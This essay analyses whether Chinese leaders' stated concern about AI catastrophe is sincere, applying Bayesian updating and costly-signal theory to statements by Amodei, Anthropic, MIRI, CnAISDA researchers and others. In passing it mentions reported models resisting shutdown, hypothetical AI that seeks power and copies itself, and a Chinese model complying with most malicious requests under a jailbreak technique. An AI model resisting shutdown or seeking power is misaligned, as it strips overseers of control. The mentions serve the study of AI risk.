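# What would change hawks' and cooperation advocates' views of Chinese concern about AI catastrophe

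## The dispute over Chinese concern about AI catastrophe, and how evidence bears on it

Many people who think advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether China's leaders share that worry and whether they would act on it. The harms they fear include AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The United States and China are the main developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. If only one of them slows down for safety, it loses ground and much of the danger remains. Much Western advice on AI policy, from chip export controls to treaties, therefore depends on what the adviser thinks Beijing wants.

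That judgement became more pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He proposed that every frontier company admit outside evaluators and that companies in democracies agree on limits. He also proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, a step that depends on China.

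### Hawks and cooperation advocates

Hawks in this dispute worry about AI risk, but they doubt that Beijing's stated concern would restrain its behavior, and they want the United States to keep its lead. Cooperation advocates share the worry about AI but think Beijing's concern is real enough, or its interests close enough to American ones, to make useful agreements possible.

The main recent text on the hawkish side is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that compares a future in which the US has a commanding lead with one in which China has caught up. Anthropic grants that more and more researchers in Chinese labs and policy circles worry about safety, but objects that practice has not followed. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. A US government testing centre also found that one model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek complied with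 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic concludes that the US should secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed while the American advantage is large. These figures show that concern among researchers had not yet changed what the labs did, but they don't show what China's leaders think or might later require.

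On the other side, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence almost entirely to people and firms tied to the United States. They also answer an older hawkish argument from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety and can negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would not react as its rival pulled ahead, and that Washington would use the lead for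 safety, in which the Trump administration has shown little interest. They acknowledge that their own claim about China describes only how it talks and behaves in public.

"Hawk" and "cooperation advocate" are loose labels, and some people fit both. ABC News, in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), reported that Dario Amodei's essay urges Washington to slow China's progress, partly by keeping the limits on advanced chips, but also says that pacing worldwide "will require cooperation with China". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". The law scholar Peter Salib also fits both labels. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he supports a mutual pacing deal and would use the threat of throttling to get it, since he thinks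 Beijing will refuse any deal that keeps China in second place permanently.

Some prominent people belong to neither camp. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticizes the hawkish case partly because he doubts that AI will transform economies and armies within a few years. The Center for American Progress quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September 2026 that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause", a view one can hold without fearing an AI catastrophe.

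### What Chinese leaders have said

Neither camp disputes the public record of Chinese statements on AI risk. In 2021 an expert committee of China's Ministry of Science and Technology wrote that AI should always stay under human control, and Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the principle in October 2023 (Sheehan, 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*). Weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI at a summit in Britain, and in July 2024 the Communist Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety. Safety frameworks written in 2024 and 2025 under the internet regulator's guidance describe a future AI that gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power, according to The Straits Times (2026, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). On 17 July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai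 that laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response should "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). In the next sentence he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint that Chinese officials often make about American technology controls.

### Belief, priority and reliability

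"China is concerned" can mean at least three things. The belief claim is that Chinese leaders think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The priority claim is that they would give up some AI progress or advantage to reduce that risk. The reliability claim is that they would keep an agreement even where cheating might go undetected. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the rest.

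Official statements are mostly evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, and even then they need interpretation. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, notes that for years party leaders used the formula "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" in contexts that suggested national control over the technology rather than the behaviour of AI systems. The party's 2024 call for oversight is better evidence because it appears in a passage on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while a separate section covers AI-generated content. Sheehan infers that the drafters had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though it remained unclear which ones.

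Alarm about AI can also be alarm about the other side's AI. In September 2026 China's State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger the country's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reported. His warning about AI risk sounds sincere, but it gives China at least as good a reason to catch up as to slow down.

A government may believe AI could kill millions and still press on because falling behind looks worse. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. Companies can reason similarly. Amodei believes the dangers are grave, but his company builds frontier models anyway, partly on the grounds that abstaining could leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Chinese policy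 advisers often cite an old party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Sheehan and Singer (2025) judged in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that Beijing was giving development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". Their judgement dates from October 2025, but such a finding can count against the claim that Beijing prioritises the risk of catastrophe without casting doubt on whether it believes the risk is real.

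Whether China would reliably keep an agreement is a separate question. Suppose China signed a limit on AI training and inspectors could catch any breach. Signing would show that China was willing to give something up, and complying would show that inspections deterred it from cheating, but neither would show what it would do unobserved. A good record on unrelated treaties would be evidence that China is reliable, but it would not show what Chinese leaders think about AI.

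Some proposals try to avoid relying on one of the claims. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, argues for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. She reasons that restraint is rational once each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. If such brakes worked, Washington would not need the reliability claim, but it would still need Beijing to want the pact. Salib would use his threat to create some of the motive that, under the priority claim, Beijing already has. A hawk and a cooperation advocate could both support such a deal while disagreeing about Chinese sincerity.

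### How far an observation should move an opinion

Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more likely if one reading is true than if the other is. Xi's speech is consistent with both sincere concern and a wish to look responsible to an audience of developing countries, so its value as evidence of concern depends on how much more likely the speech is in the first case than in the second.

Bayes' rule puts this into numbers. Express an opinion as odds, then multiply by the ratio of two probabilities:

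odds after = odds before × (probability of the act if the concern is sincere ÷ probability of the act if it is not)

The figures here are invented to illustrate the rule, and nobody has measured such probabilities for China. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing's concern is sincere. Beijing then takes a low-stakes step, such as signing a declaration without obligations. If a sincerely concerned government would do this with probability 0.8 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.6, the chance of sincerity rises to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. A worried government would be expected to sign, but the observer learns little from the signature because an unconcerned government would probably sign too.

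An act that is rare on either reading might have a probability of 0.3 if Chinese concern is sincere and 0.03 if it is not. If the act happens, the probability of sincerity rises from 50% to 0.3 ÷ 0.33, or 91%. If it does not happen, the probability falls only to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.97), about 42%, because even a sincere government would probably not have done it. The absence of a dramatic gesture is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. The pattern reverses for an easy act such as signing, where a refusal by Beijing would have lowered the probability to 33%. On these numbers, Chinese silence about AI risk would have been stronger evidence than Chinese statements are.

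The same acts affect people differently depending on their initial beliefs. The table adds a doubter who starts at 20% and a believer who starts at 80%.

| Illustrative chance that the concern is sincere | Doubter | Even odds | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| After the cheap act | 25% | 57% | 84% |
| After refusal of the cheap act | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| After the rare act | 71% | 91% | 98% |
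| After no rare act | 15% | 42% | 74% |

The doubter and the believer start 60 points apart. The easy act leaves them 59 points apart, while the rare one brings them within 27 points of each other. This partly explains why years of Chinese statements have not settled the dispute. People can read the same speeches, reason soundly about them, and still disagree about as much as they did before.

Ten weak pieces of evidence, each with the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, would move an observer from even odds to about 95%, but only if they were independent, and official statements seldom are. The call to keep AI under human control appears in the ministry committee's norms of 2021, the initiative of 2023 and the speech of 2026, but once the leadership has adopted a formula, officials repeat it whatever they privately think. The change in who uses the formula is somewhat more informative. In 2021 it came from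 a committee under one ministry, and by 2023 Xi was using it.

Analysts of China already reason this way, usually without numbers. Sheehan declined to treat the Bletchley signature as proof of concern, because the declaration placed no new requirements on anyone and China had another motive to sign, the fear of being shut out of international rule-making. China was therefore likely to sign whether or not it was concerned. Sheehan and Singer asked whether the 2025 safety framework was written for foreigners or for Chinese officials and developers, since a text for domestic use is more likely to reflect what its writers think. An official English translation suggested a foreign audience. But the regulator released the framework at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting that would have suited a diplomatic purpose, and the earlier version had already led to Chinese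 technical standards. They concluded that the main audience was domestic. This is modest evidence for the belief claim, and it applies more to the experts and regulators who worked on the text than to the top leadership.

Hawks and cooperation advocates may also disagree about the probabilities themselves. Someone who thinks an unconcerned China would sign any declaration on offer will put the probability of its signing at 0.8 instead of 0.6. That is the same as the probability for a concerned China, so the signature is no evidence of concern. This is often the real disagreement, and it is easier to resolve than a dispute over sincerity in general, because history and knowledge of Chinese institutions provide some evidence of what an unconcerned government would do.

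### Costly signals

When insincere people rarely do something, it is usually because it is hard to fake, and scholars of international relations have built a theory on that point. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which a government can send whether or not they are true, from indices, which observers trust because they think the behaviour is tied to the government's real capabilities or intentions. A speech is a signal, while the way a government uses a scarce resource when it expects nobody to look is closer to an index.

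In a 1997 article on how states signal their foreign policy interests, James Fearon described two ways a government can make its words believable. It can sink costs, by spending resources now that it cannot recover. Or it can tie its hands, by arranging matters so that it will suffer later if it breaks its word, for instance by making a promise before an audience that would punish a retreat. Mobilising troops in a crisis is the standard example of a costly signal. It is expensive, so a rival can infer that the state cares about the outcome, and it also leaves the state better placed to fight.

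Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) added two more mechanisms, installment costs and reducible costs. A government pays installment costs over time after making the commitment. It pays reducible costs at the start but can recover them later, depending on what it does. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms could make a sender more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low.

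Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four types to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A public commitment to test models is an example of tying hands. Licensing rules for algorithms and large investments in testing facilities are sunk costs. Ongoing verification of AI systems, or an accounting of the chips in data centres, is an installment cost, and investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret is a reducible cost. The report also warns that not every signal is intentional, and that private companies, which lead much of AI development, may see costs differently from their governments. This matters when observers infer Beijing's views from a Chinese lab's conduct.

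The dispute about China needs a tighter definition of a costly signal than CSET's, which counts a signal as costly if the sender would suffer for backing down. The signal should be an act that a government without the claimed concern would find too burdensome to imitate. Many burdensome acts fail this test because they serve another purpose. China's binding AI rules have cost its companies time and money, but Sheehan and Singer find that the main motive for them has been control over politically sensitive content, so a government that cared nothing about AI catastrophe would have imposed them too.

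The gestures that would reassure a rival, such as giving up a capability, usually hurt even a sincere state, so it may not make them. This is why the rare act in the example had a probability of only 0.3 under sincere concern. The same reasoning gives cooperation advocates a fair reply when hawks ask why a worried China has not done more.

Hawks can draw on *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which examines how the United States could convince others that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to crush them. It identifies two obstacles. The first is that a state's incentives change as it gains power. Restraint today reflects the incentives the state has now, and once it is close to overwhelming superiority, it may have far more to gain from breaking its word than its reputation is worth. An aggressive government could therefore act with restraint until it was strong enough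 to stop. The second obstacle is that governments change. Leaders leave office and those who stay change their minds, but the standard models assume that a state's character is fixed.

Patell and Guest wrote about American promises, but both obstacles apply equally to Chinese ones, and they weaken the reliability claim most. A sacrifice by China in 2026 can be strong evidence that its present leaders fear AI and will give things up to reduce the danger, but it can still be poor evidence of what they or their successors would do with a secret lead in 2030. Cooperation advocates can answer that the same doubt applies to Washington, which is a reason to verify compliance on both sides rather than refuse to deal.

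### Readings closed to evidence

All of this assumes that evidence can change the observer's mind. The political scientist Ole Holsti documented a case in which it seemed unable to. In work published in the 1960s, Holsti analysed the public statements of John Foster Dulles, US Secretary of State from 1953 to 1959, and coded their descriptions of the Soviet Union for hostility, strength, success, and how good or bad it was in general. Dulles noticed when Soviet behaviour grew less hostile, but his general opinion of the Soviet Union stayed as bad as before because he attributed the milder behaviour to weakness or failure. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles saw economic necessity, and worried that the men might go to work on weapons. Holsti called this outlook an "inherent bad faith" model of the opponent. Someone who holds it takes even friendly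 acts as confirmation, by treating them as tricks or signs of weakness.

Holsti's finding is about how Dulles handled information and does not show that he misjudged the Soviet Union. A closed reading can be correct, but its holder would have no way of finding out if it were wrong. He considers every friendly act equally probable whether or not the other side is acting in good faith, so the likelihood ratio is always one.

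Ding makes a similar charge against today's hawks. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he compares the company's policy writing to religious doctrine and accuses the company of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. The charge is only partly fair on the question of Chinese concern, because none of the seven assumptions Ding disputes is about whether Chinese leaders fear an AI catastrophe, and Anthropic favours safety talks and concedes that Chinese researchers worry. Ding's criticism is stronger when he says Anthropic should acknowledge that the tighter chip controls it supports may undermine the cooperation it says it wants.

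The charitable reading can be just as closed to evidence. People who hold it treat each reassuring act as sincere and each hostile one as a reaction to American pressure. They attribute secrecy to fear of sanctions and rapid development to fear of encirclement. This reading has a respectable theoretical basis, since Jervis and others showed how two states that want only security can frighten each other into an arms race. Rendall and colleagues make a reasonable claim of this type when they say that China is not racing now but might feel compelled to if American talk of a race takes hold. But the claim becomes unfalsifiable if it is held without limits, because restraint is then taken to show that China is peaceful, and racing to show that Washington provoked it.

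Hawks and cooperation advocates can each fit Beijing's response to Amodei's September essay to their own view. The Foreign Ministry spoke of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook, as ABC News reported. A hawk can say that China was offered a slowdown and answered with abuse. A cooperation advocate can say that the offer came tied to a plan for holding China back, which any Chinese government would have rejected, whether or not it was worried about AI. The advocate's point is strong, which makes the response poor evidence for either side. Treating it as a sign of hidden goodwill would also be a mistake.

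A simple check can show whether a reading is closed. The average of the possible later opinions, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the opinion held before the observation. In the example, the rare act had an overall probability of 16.5%, and 0.165 × 91% plus 0.835 × 42% equals the original 50%. If the act would raise the figure, its absence must lower it, even if only slightly. So a hawk who says an offer of inspections would prove nothing, because an unconcerned China would make one just as readily as a concerned one, cannot count a refusal as proof of bad faith. Likewise, a cooperation advocate who excuses a refusal because a sincere government would be just as likely to refuse cannot count an acceptance as evidence of sincerity.

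## What hawks and cooperation advocates have said would change their minds

Hawks and cooperation advocates have published a great deal on China since mid-2025, but few of their texts contain a stated condition, meaning a person's own statement that a specified observation would change their view. It is easiest to judge whether someone's reading of Beijing is open to evidence when they have made such a statement beforehand. Some writers offer an indicator, an observation they call informative without saying how much it would change their view. Others make policy demands, which concern what a government should do and require no observation of China. A few only gather evidence for a conclusion they already hold.

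### Hawkish demands and one possible indicator

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party "does not seek complementarity or coexistence" with the United States and wants "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He saw the main question for American policy as how to keep China behind for as long as possible in the technologies that matter most for AI, and he asked for stricter controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. He attached no condition to his account of the party's aims, so it is hard to tell what Chinese conduct would lead him to revise it.

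Part of Chhabra's evidence was a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, at which Xi told officials to "face up to the gap" and "firmly seize the initiative". The official readout of the same session also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) cites that passage as a sign that China's highest leaders have noticed the danger. Both quotations are accurate and compatible, but each camp has used the one that suits it. Chhabra's passage counts against the priority claim, and the other supports the belief claim.

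Anthropic came closer to an indicator in its *2028* paper of 14 May 2026. It objected that concern among Chinese researchers had not produced "safety practices on par with labs in the US". A reader can infer that parity would answer the objection, and parity can be measured. None of the 13 leading Chinese labs had disclosed tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In April 2026 an independent assessment of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, found that it refused requests in these areas far less often than American frontier models did. Anthropic also complained that Chinese labs often publish their models' weights (the numbers that make a model work), which lets anyone remove the safeguards. Outsiders could check for improvement in disclosure, refusal rates and the handling of weights.

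Anthropic did not say that parity would change its view of Beijing or its advice to Washington. The only condition it attached to safety talks concerns the United States. It wrote that prospects "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It supported such talks "to the extent this is possible", and Amodei used the same phrase in September 2026 about coordination with authoritarian governments. In these texts, neither explained what would show that coordination had become possible, so a reader cannot tell from them whether Anthropic should regard an offer of talks from Beijing as a change in China.

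The essay's demands on China were firmer. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes Amodei's request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" and his call to act against smuggling and against Chinese use of data centres abroad. Amodei did not suggest that Beijing could get these controls lifted by making its labs safer.

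### Amodei's two conditions for stopping

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published at the end of November, contains the plainest conditional promise from a hawk. Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The same sentence warns against letting authoritarian states build AI first, but the condition for stopping is about AI's safety, not China. The evidence that could trigger it would come from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, or from a serious failure in a laboratory, and either could happen whatever Beijing thinks. Amodei made no exception for the case where China carried on, so, read literally, the promise means Anthropic would stop even then. He did not say what evidence would convince the company that AI can't be built safely.

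His second condition does involve China. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*, a report on the Chinese site DoNews, Amodei wrote on social media on the evening of 6 December 2026 that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause alone, but that he would support a truly global and verifiable pause. He thought such a pause very unlikely, and a lasting one even less likely, but worth attempting. Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) states explicitly that the pause would have to include China. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reported that Amodei thought other measures were more practical, including national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one).

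A week earlier he had called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not get there first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. A verified global pause would address only the first of these reasons. Either he had changed his position within a week, or he gave more weight to the fear of being overtaken than to the other two reasons.

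In his December statement, Amodei gave a condition for supporting a policy, not for changing a belief. If Beijing signed a pause and complied under inspection, he could back it and still think that Chinese leaders were indifferent to catastrophe and had signed to hold America back. The pause would be evidence for the priority claim only to the extent that fear of AI was China's most likely reason for accepting it.

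Only a finished agreement would meet the condition. Amodei gave no weight to steps Beijing might take toward one, such as admitting inspectors to one lab or capping one training run. People are likely to see steps like these first.

Astral Codex Ten's 2025 blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a more exact condition. Its author fears superintelligence, supports chip controls and wants the United States to win. The essay responds to people who oppose safety laws on the grounds that China would gain. It grants that this objection will become relevant if safety rules grow strong enough to slow American AI substantially and China has also ended its chip shortage, which the author expects in the 2030s. Until then, the essay argues, safety laws would have little effect on the American lead. The United States has about ten times China's computing power, and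 the laws under discussion at the time would add 1 to 2% to the cost of training a model, reducing the tenfold advantage to about 9.8. The condition concerns what China can do and leaves open what its leaders fear.

In the same essay, the author infers from China's strategy that its leaders probably don't believe in superintelligence. The author describes that strategy as following closely, accepting models one or two years behind the American ones, and trying to win by putting AI into factories, robots and drones. Leaders who believed in superintelligence, the author reasons, would not be so relaxed about the gap. If this reasoning is sound, a sudden, all-out Chinese effort to close the gap would be evidence that Beijing had started to take superintelligence seriously. Most hawks would see the same effort as proof of a race, so it could strengthen part of the belief claim while weakening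 the priority claim.

The inference is weaker than it looks because China may have had little choice. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese labs blame export controls for their shortage of computing power. A government that cannot buy or make enough chips will fall a year or two behind whether or not it minds being behind.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The most specific indicators from people open to cooperation concern the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. It calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. Singer and colleagues traced its origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents.

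CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its public champion is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Its other leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. Singer and colleagues think its experts appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk. At its launch, CnAISDA circulated a document calling for "early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks".

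In mid-2025 CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own and no website in Chinese, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. Some of CnAISDA's members test models, but it does not appear to have been set up to do so itself. It mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. The Chinese text of its launch document calls for early warnings about dangerous systems but does not mention "thresholds".

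Singer and colleagues judge that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. If so, CnAISDA's creation, like China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration, is weak evidence about what China's leaders fear. What the leaders later allow CnAISDA to do is more informative, and the three researchers proposed several ways to judge it.

They named the first test in June 2025, saying that the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July would be "an early litmus test" of CnAISDA's influence at home. They would look at how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier AI safety and whether concrete commitments followed. Announcing a test in advance makes its result harder to explain away, and few people in this dispute have done it.

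The result was mixed. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary by the same researchers published in AI Frontiers after the conference, reported that Premier Li Qiang had announced support for a World AI Cooperation Organization, and that China's international effort was increasingly focused on spreading AI around the world. Seventeen Chinese companies had signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024. At the conference, companies renewed them under CnAISDA's name with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek, one of the original signatories, did not. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, along with the results of tests on Chinese and foreign models.

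The researchers called the laboratory's work a significant step forward but concluded that frontier safety still came second to development and growth. That is a fair summary, but they did not say whether the test had been passed. The test was flawed because they had not specified how many commitments, or from whom, would count as success. A hawk could therefore cite DeepSeek's absence as evidence of failure, and an advocate could cite the new framework as evidence of success.

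The commentary added three indicators. One is whether Chinese developers keep their commitments, which the researchers called "a key indicator for safety concerns in China". At that time, none of the Chinese companies that had signed earlier international commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul had fulfilled them. Compliance by companies elsewhere was also patchy, so the Chinese firms' failure provides little evidence about China in particular. Full compliance by Chinese firms would be more informative because it would be unusual. It would mostly be evidence of the companies' priorities, and of the leadership's only if officials had pressed for it.

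A larger role for CnAISDA within China would be "even stronger evidence of focus from Chinese leadership" on frontier risks, they wrote. This is the best of their indicators, because a government that wanted only a voice abroad would have little reason to give safety experts authority over its own companies. But Chinese regulators already make companies check their models for politically sensitive output, and a government unconcerned about catastrophe might give CnAISDA more of that work. The evidence would be strong only if CnAISDA tested for catastrophic dangers and could delay a model that failed.

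The last of the three, which they called the "truest test", is whether CnAISDA can help shift the whole Chinese system from talk to action. This test is important, but it is too broad for two people who disagree to score the same way.

### What other cooperation texts offer

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American research group that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), updated on 13 October, lists 13 entries to support its opening claim that China has "consistently signaled a willingness to engage". Most are speeches, signatures and warnings by Chinese officials or scientists. MIRI did not include anything about how Chinese labs behave or name any act by Beijing that would weaken the claim.

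The 13 entries are also not all independent, since Yi Zeng, a scientist who has warned about extinction for years, appears in four of them. The most informative entry is a September 2026 document by China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, which discusses both self-improving AI and reports of models resisting shutdown. Officials who write technical standards have less reason than diplomats to please foreigners. The document supports the belief claim, at least for the people who wrote it, but does not affect the other two claims.

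Brian Tse founded Concordia AI, which advises Chinese government bodies, takes part in setting national standards and helps labs write safety frameworks. He discussed Chinese policy in *Chinese AI*, a late 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host offered the episode's nearest thing to a test of whether China is in an all-out race. He reasoned that a country in such a race would buy every chip it could get, but China had refused to buy Nvidia's H20 chips after the Trump administration made them available. He added that this did not rule out "a hidden agenda".

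That argument has the right form because it identifies something a racing government would be unlikely to do, though how unlikely depends on the kind of race. Chhabra describes a Chinese strategy of becoming independent of foreign supplies while making other countries dependent on China. A government following that strategy might refuse American chips to build up its own chipmakers, accepting slower progress now for a stronger position later. Chinese companies also had other sources of computing power. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Refusing the H20 is therefore evidence against a reckless race, but it does little to show whether China is being cautious about AI or competing patiently.

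Tse told the host about a Chinese survey taken after the release of ChatGPT. Respondents thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as capable as people in every area, could threaten human existence. They still wanted it developed because they thought the risks were largely controllable. The survey does not show what the leadership thinks, but its respondents believed in the danger without wanting to stop, which is the attitude hawks suspect Beijing of holding.

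Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of the three philosophers who wrote the 2026 article on the risks of an AI race, came closer to stating what would change their minds in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that no country serves its own interests by racing, but they "do not take a stand" on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race "no matter what happens". Evidence that China would race regardless would therefore make their argument inapplicable, although it would not commit them to the opposite conclusion. They call this case unrealistic, because no country is guaranteed to race and because restraint by one makes racing by the other less likely.

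They also list signs that no race was under way in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and many frontier models had public weights. They consider all of this quite unlikely in a real race, so a reversal should count as evidence that one had begun. The last sign has been less clear since May 2026, when Anthropic wrote that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models private. Companies may do that because they need to earn money, so this change alone would not justify much alarm.

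A researcher who co-wrote a 2025 workshop paper on Chinese AI regulation suggested that Beijing require labs to have frontier safety policies, which are published rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and responding to any they find. The researcher did not expect American leaders to believe Chinese speeches while every Chinese frontier lab had weaker safety practices than the least careful American one. The researcher wrote that this would change if China passed a binding law at least as strong as SB 53, the Californian law that requires such policies. This is a prediction about how other people would react, not a condition for changing the researcher's own mind.

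The hawkish texts only weakly support the prediction. Such a law would address part of Anthropic's complaint about Chinese safety practices, but Anthropic and Chhabra have other reasons for wanting a lead, and neither has said that Chinese legislation would change their advice.

The researcher did say in the same piece that they would worry somewhat less about Chinese AI if the companies tested new models for dangerous abilities before release and followed published safety policies. But this condition concerns how dangerous Chinese models are, and the researcher already accepted that catastrophic risk was on the party's agenda. The researcher also put the chance that DeepSeek secretly runs state-of-the-art tests for dangerous abilities at less than one in five. DeepSeek could overturn that estimate by publishing results from such tests.

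### How few conditions there are

The table grades each text by what it offers and gives the claim about Beijing that it concerns.

| Text | Observation or wording | Grade | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer and colleagues, June 2025 | July conference as "an early litmus test" | Indicator | Belief, priority |
| AI Frontiers, 2025 | Labs keep commitments; CnAISDA gains a domestic role | Indicators | Belief, priority |
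| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025 | Rival certain to race "no matter what happens" | Close to a stated condition | Priority |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2025 | Heavy US safety rules and an end to China's chip shortage | Stated condition about capacity | None |
| The Cognitive Revolution, late 2025 | China refuses H20 chips | Indicator | Priority |
| Researcher on safety policies, late 2025 | Chinese labs test models and follow published policies | Stated condition about the danger from labs | None |
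| Chhabra, 2 December 2025 | Keep China behind "for as long as possible" | Policy demand | None |
| Anthropic, 14 May 2026 | Practices "on par with labs in the US" | Policy demand, implied indicator | Priority |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Coordination "to the extent this is possible" | Policy demand | Reliability |
| MIRI, 13 October 2026 | China's "willingness to engage" | Nothing | Belief |
| Amodei, November 2026 | "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" | Stated condition about AI | None |
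| Amodei's post, 6 December 2026 | Verifiable global pause that includes China | Stated condition for a policy | Priority |

None of the hawks or cooperation advocates in the table names a Chinese act that would change their mind about whether Beijing's concern would restrain it. A search of these twelve texts, which date from June 2025 to December 2026, found no explicit statements of the form "I would be wrong about Beijing if". The search covered public writing and broadcasts, most of them in English. People may have been more forthcoming in private dialogues, long interviews or exchanges on social media.

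Part of the silence is probably because Senate testimony and campaign memos are meant to persuade, and their writers gain little by saying what would prove them wrong. It also matters that much of their advice has other grounds and would stand whatever they learned about Beijing's sincerity.

### Whether hawks need a lead whatever Beijing believes

The passage on China in Amodei's first essay shows that a hawkish policy need not depend on whether Chinese concern is sincere. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply, quotes and summarises the passage. Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, since otherwise those projects would pull ahead. He thought a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" because Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies were carefully preventing, and even if they avoided those risks,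 they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Together, the two reasons imply that China would be dangerous whether or not it was careful, since a careless government might lose control of its AI and a careful one would keep control of a powerful weapon. So no discovery about how much Chinese leaders fear catastrophe could overturn the conclusion. Anthropic's case for a lead is similar. It rests on the party's use of AI for repression, the military balance, and the fear that a close race would push companies in both countries to skip precautions. The first two would apply whether or not the Chinese government worried about AI.

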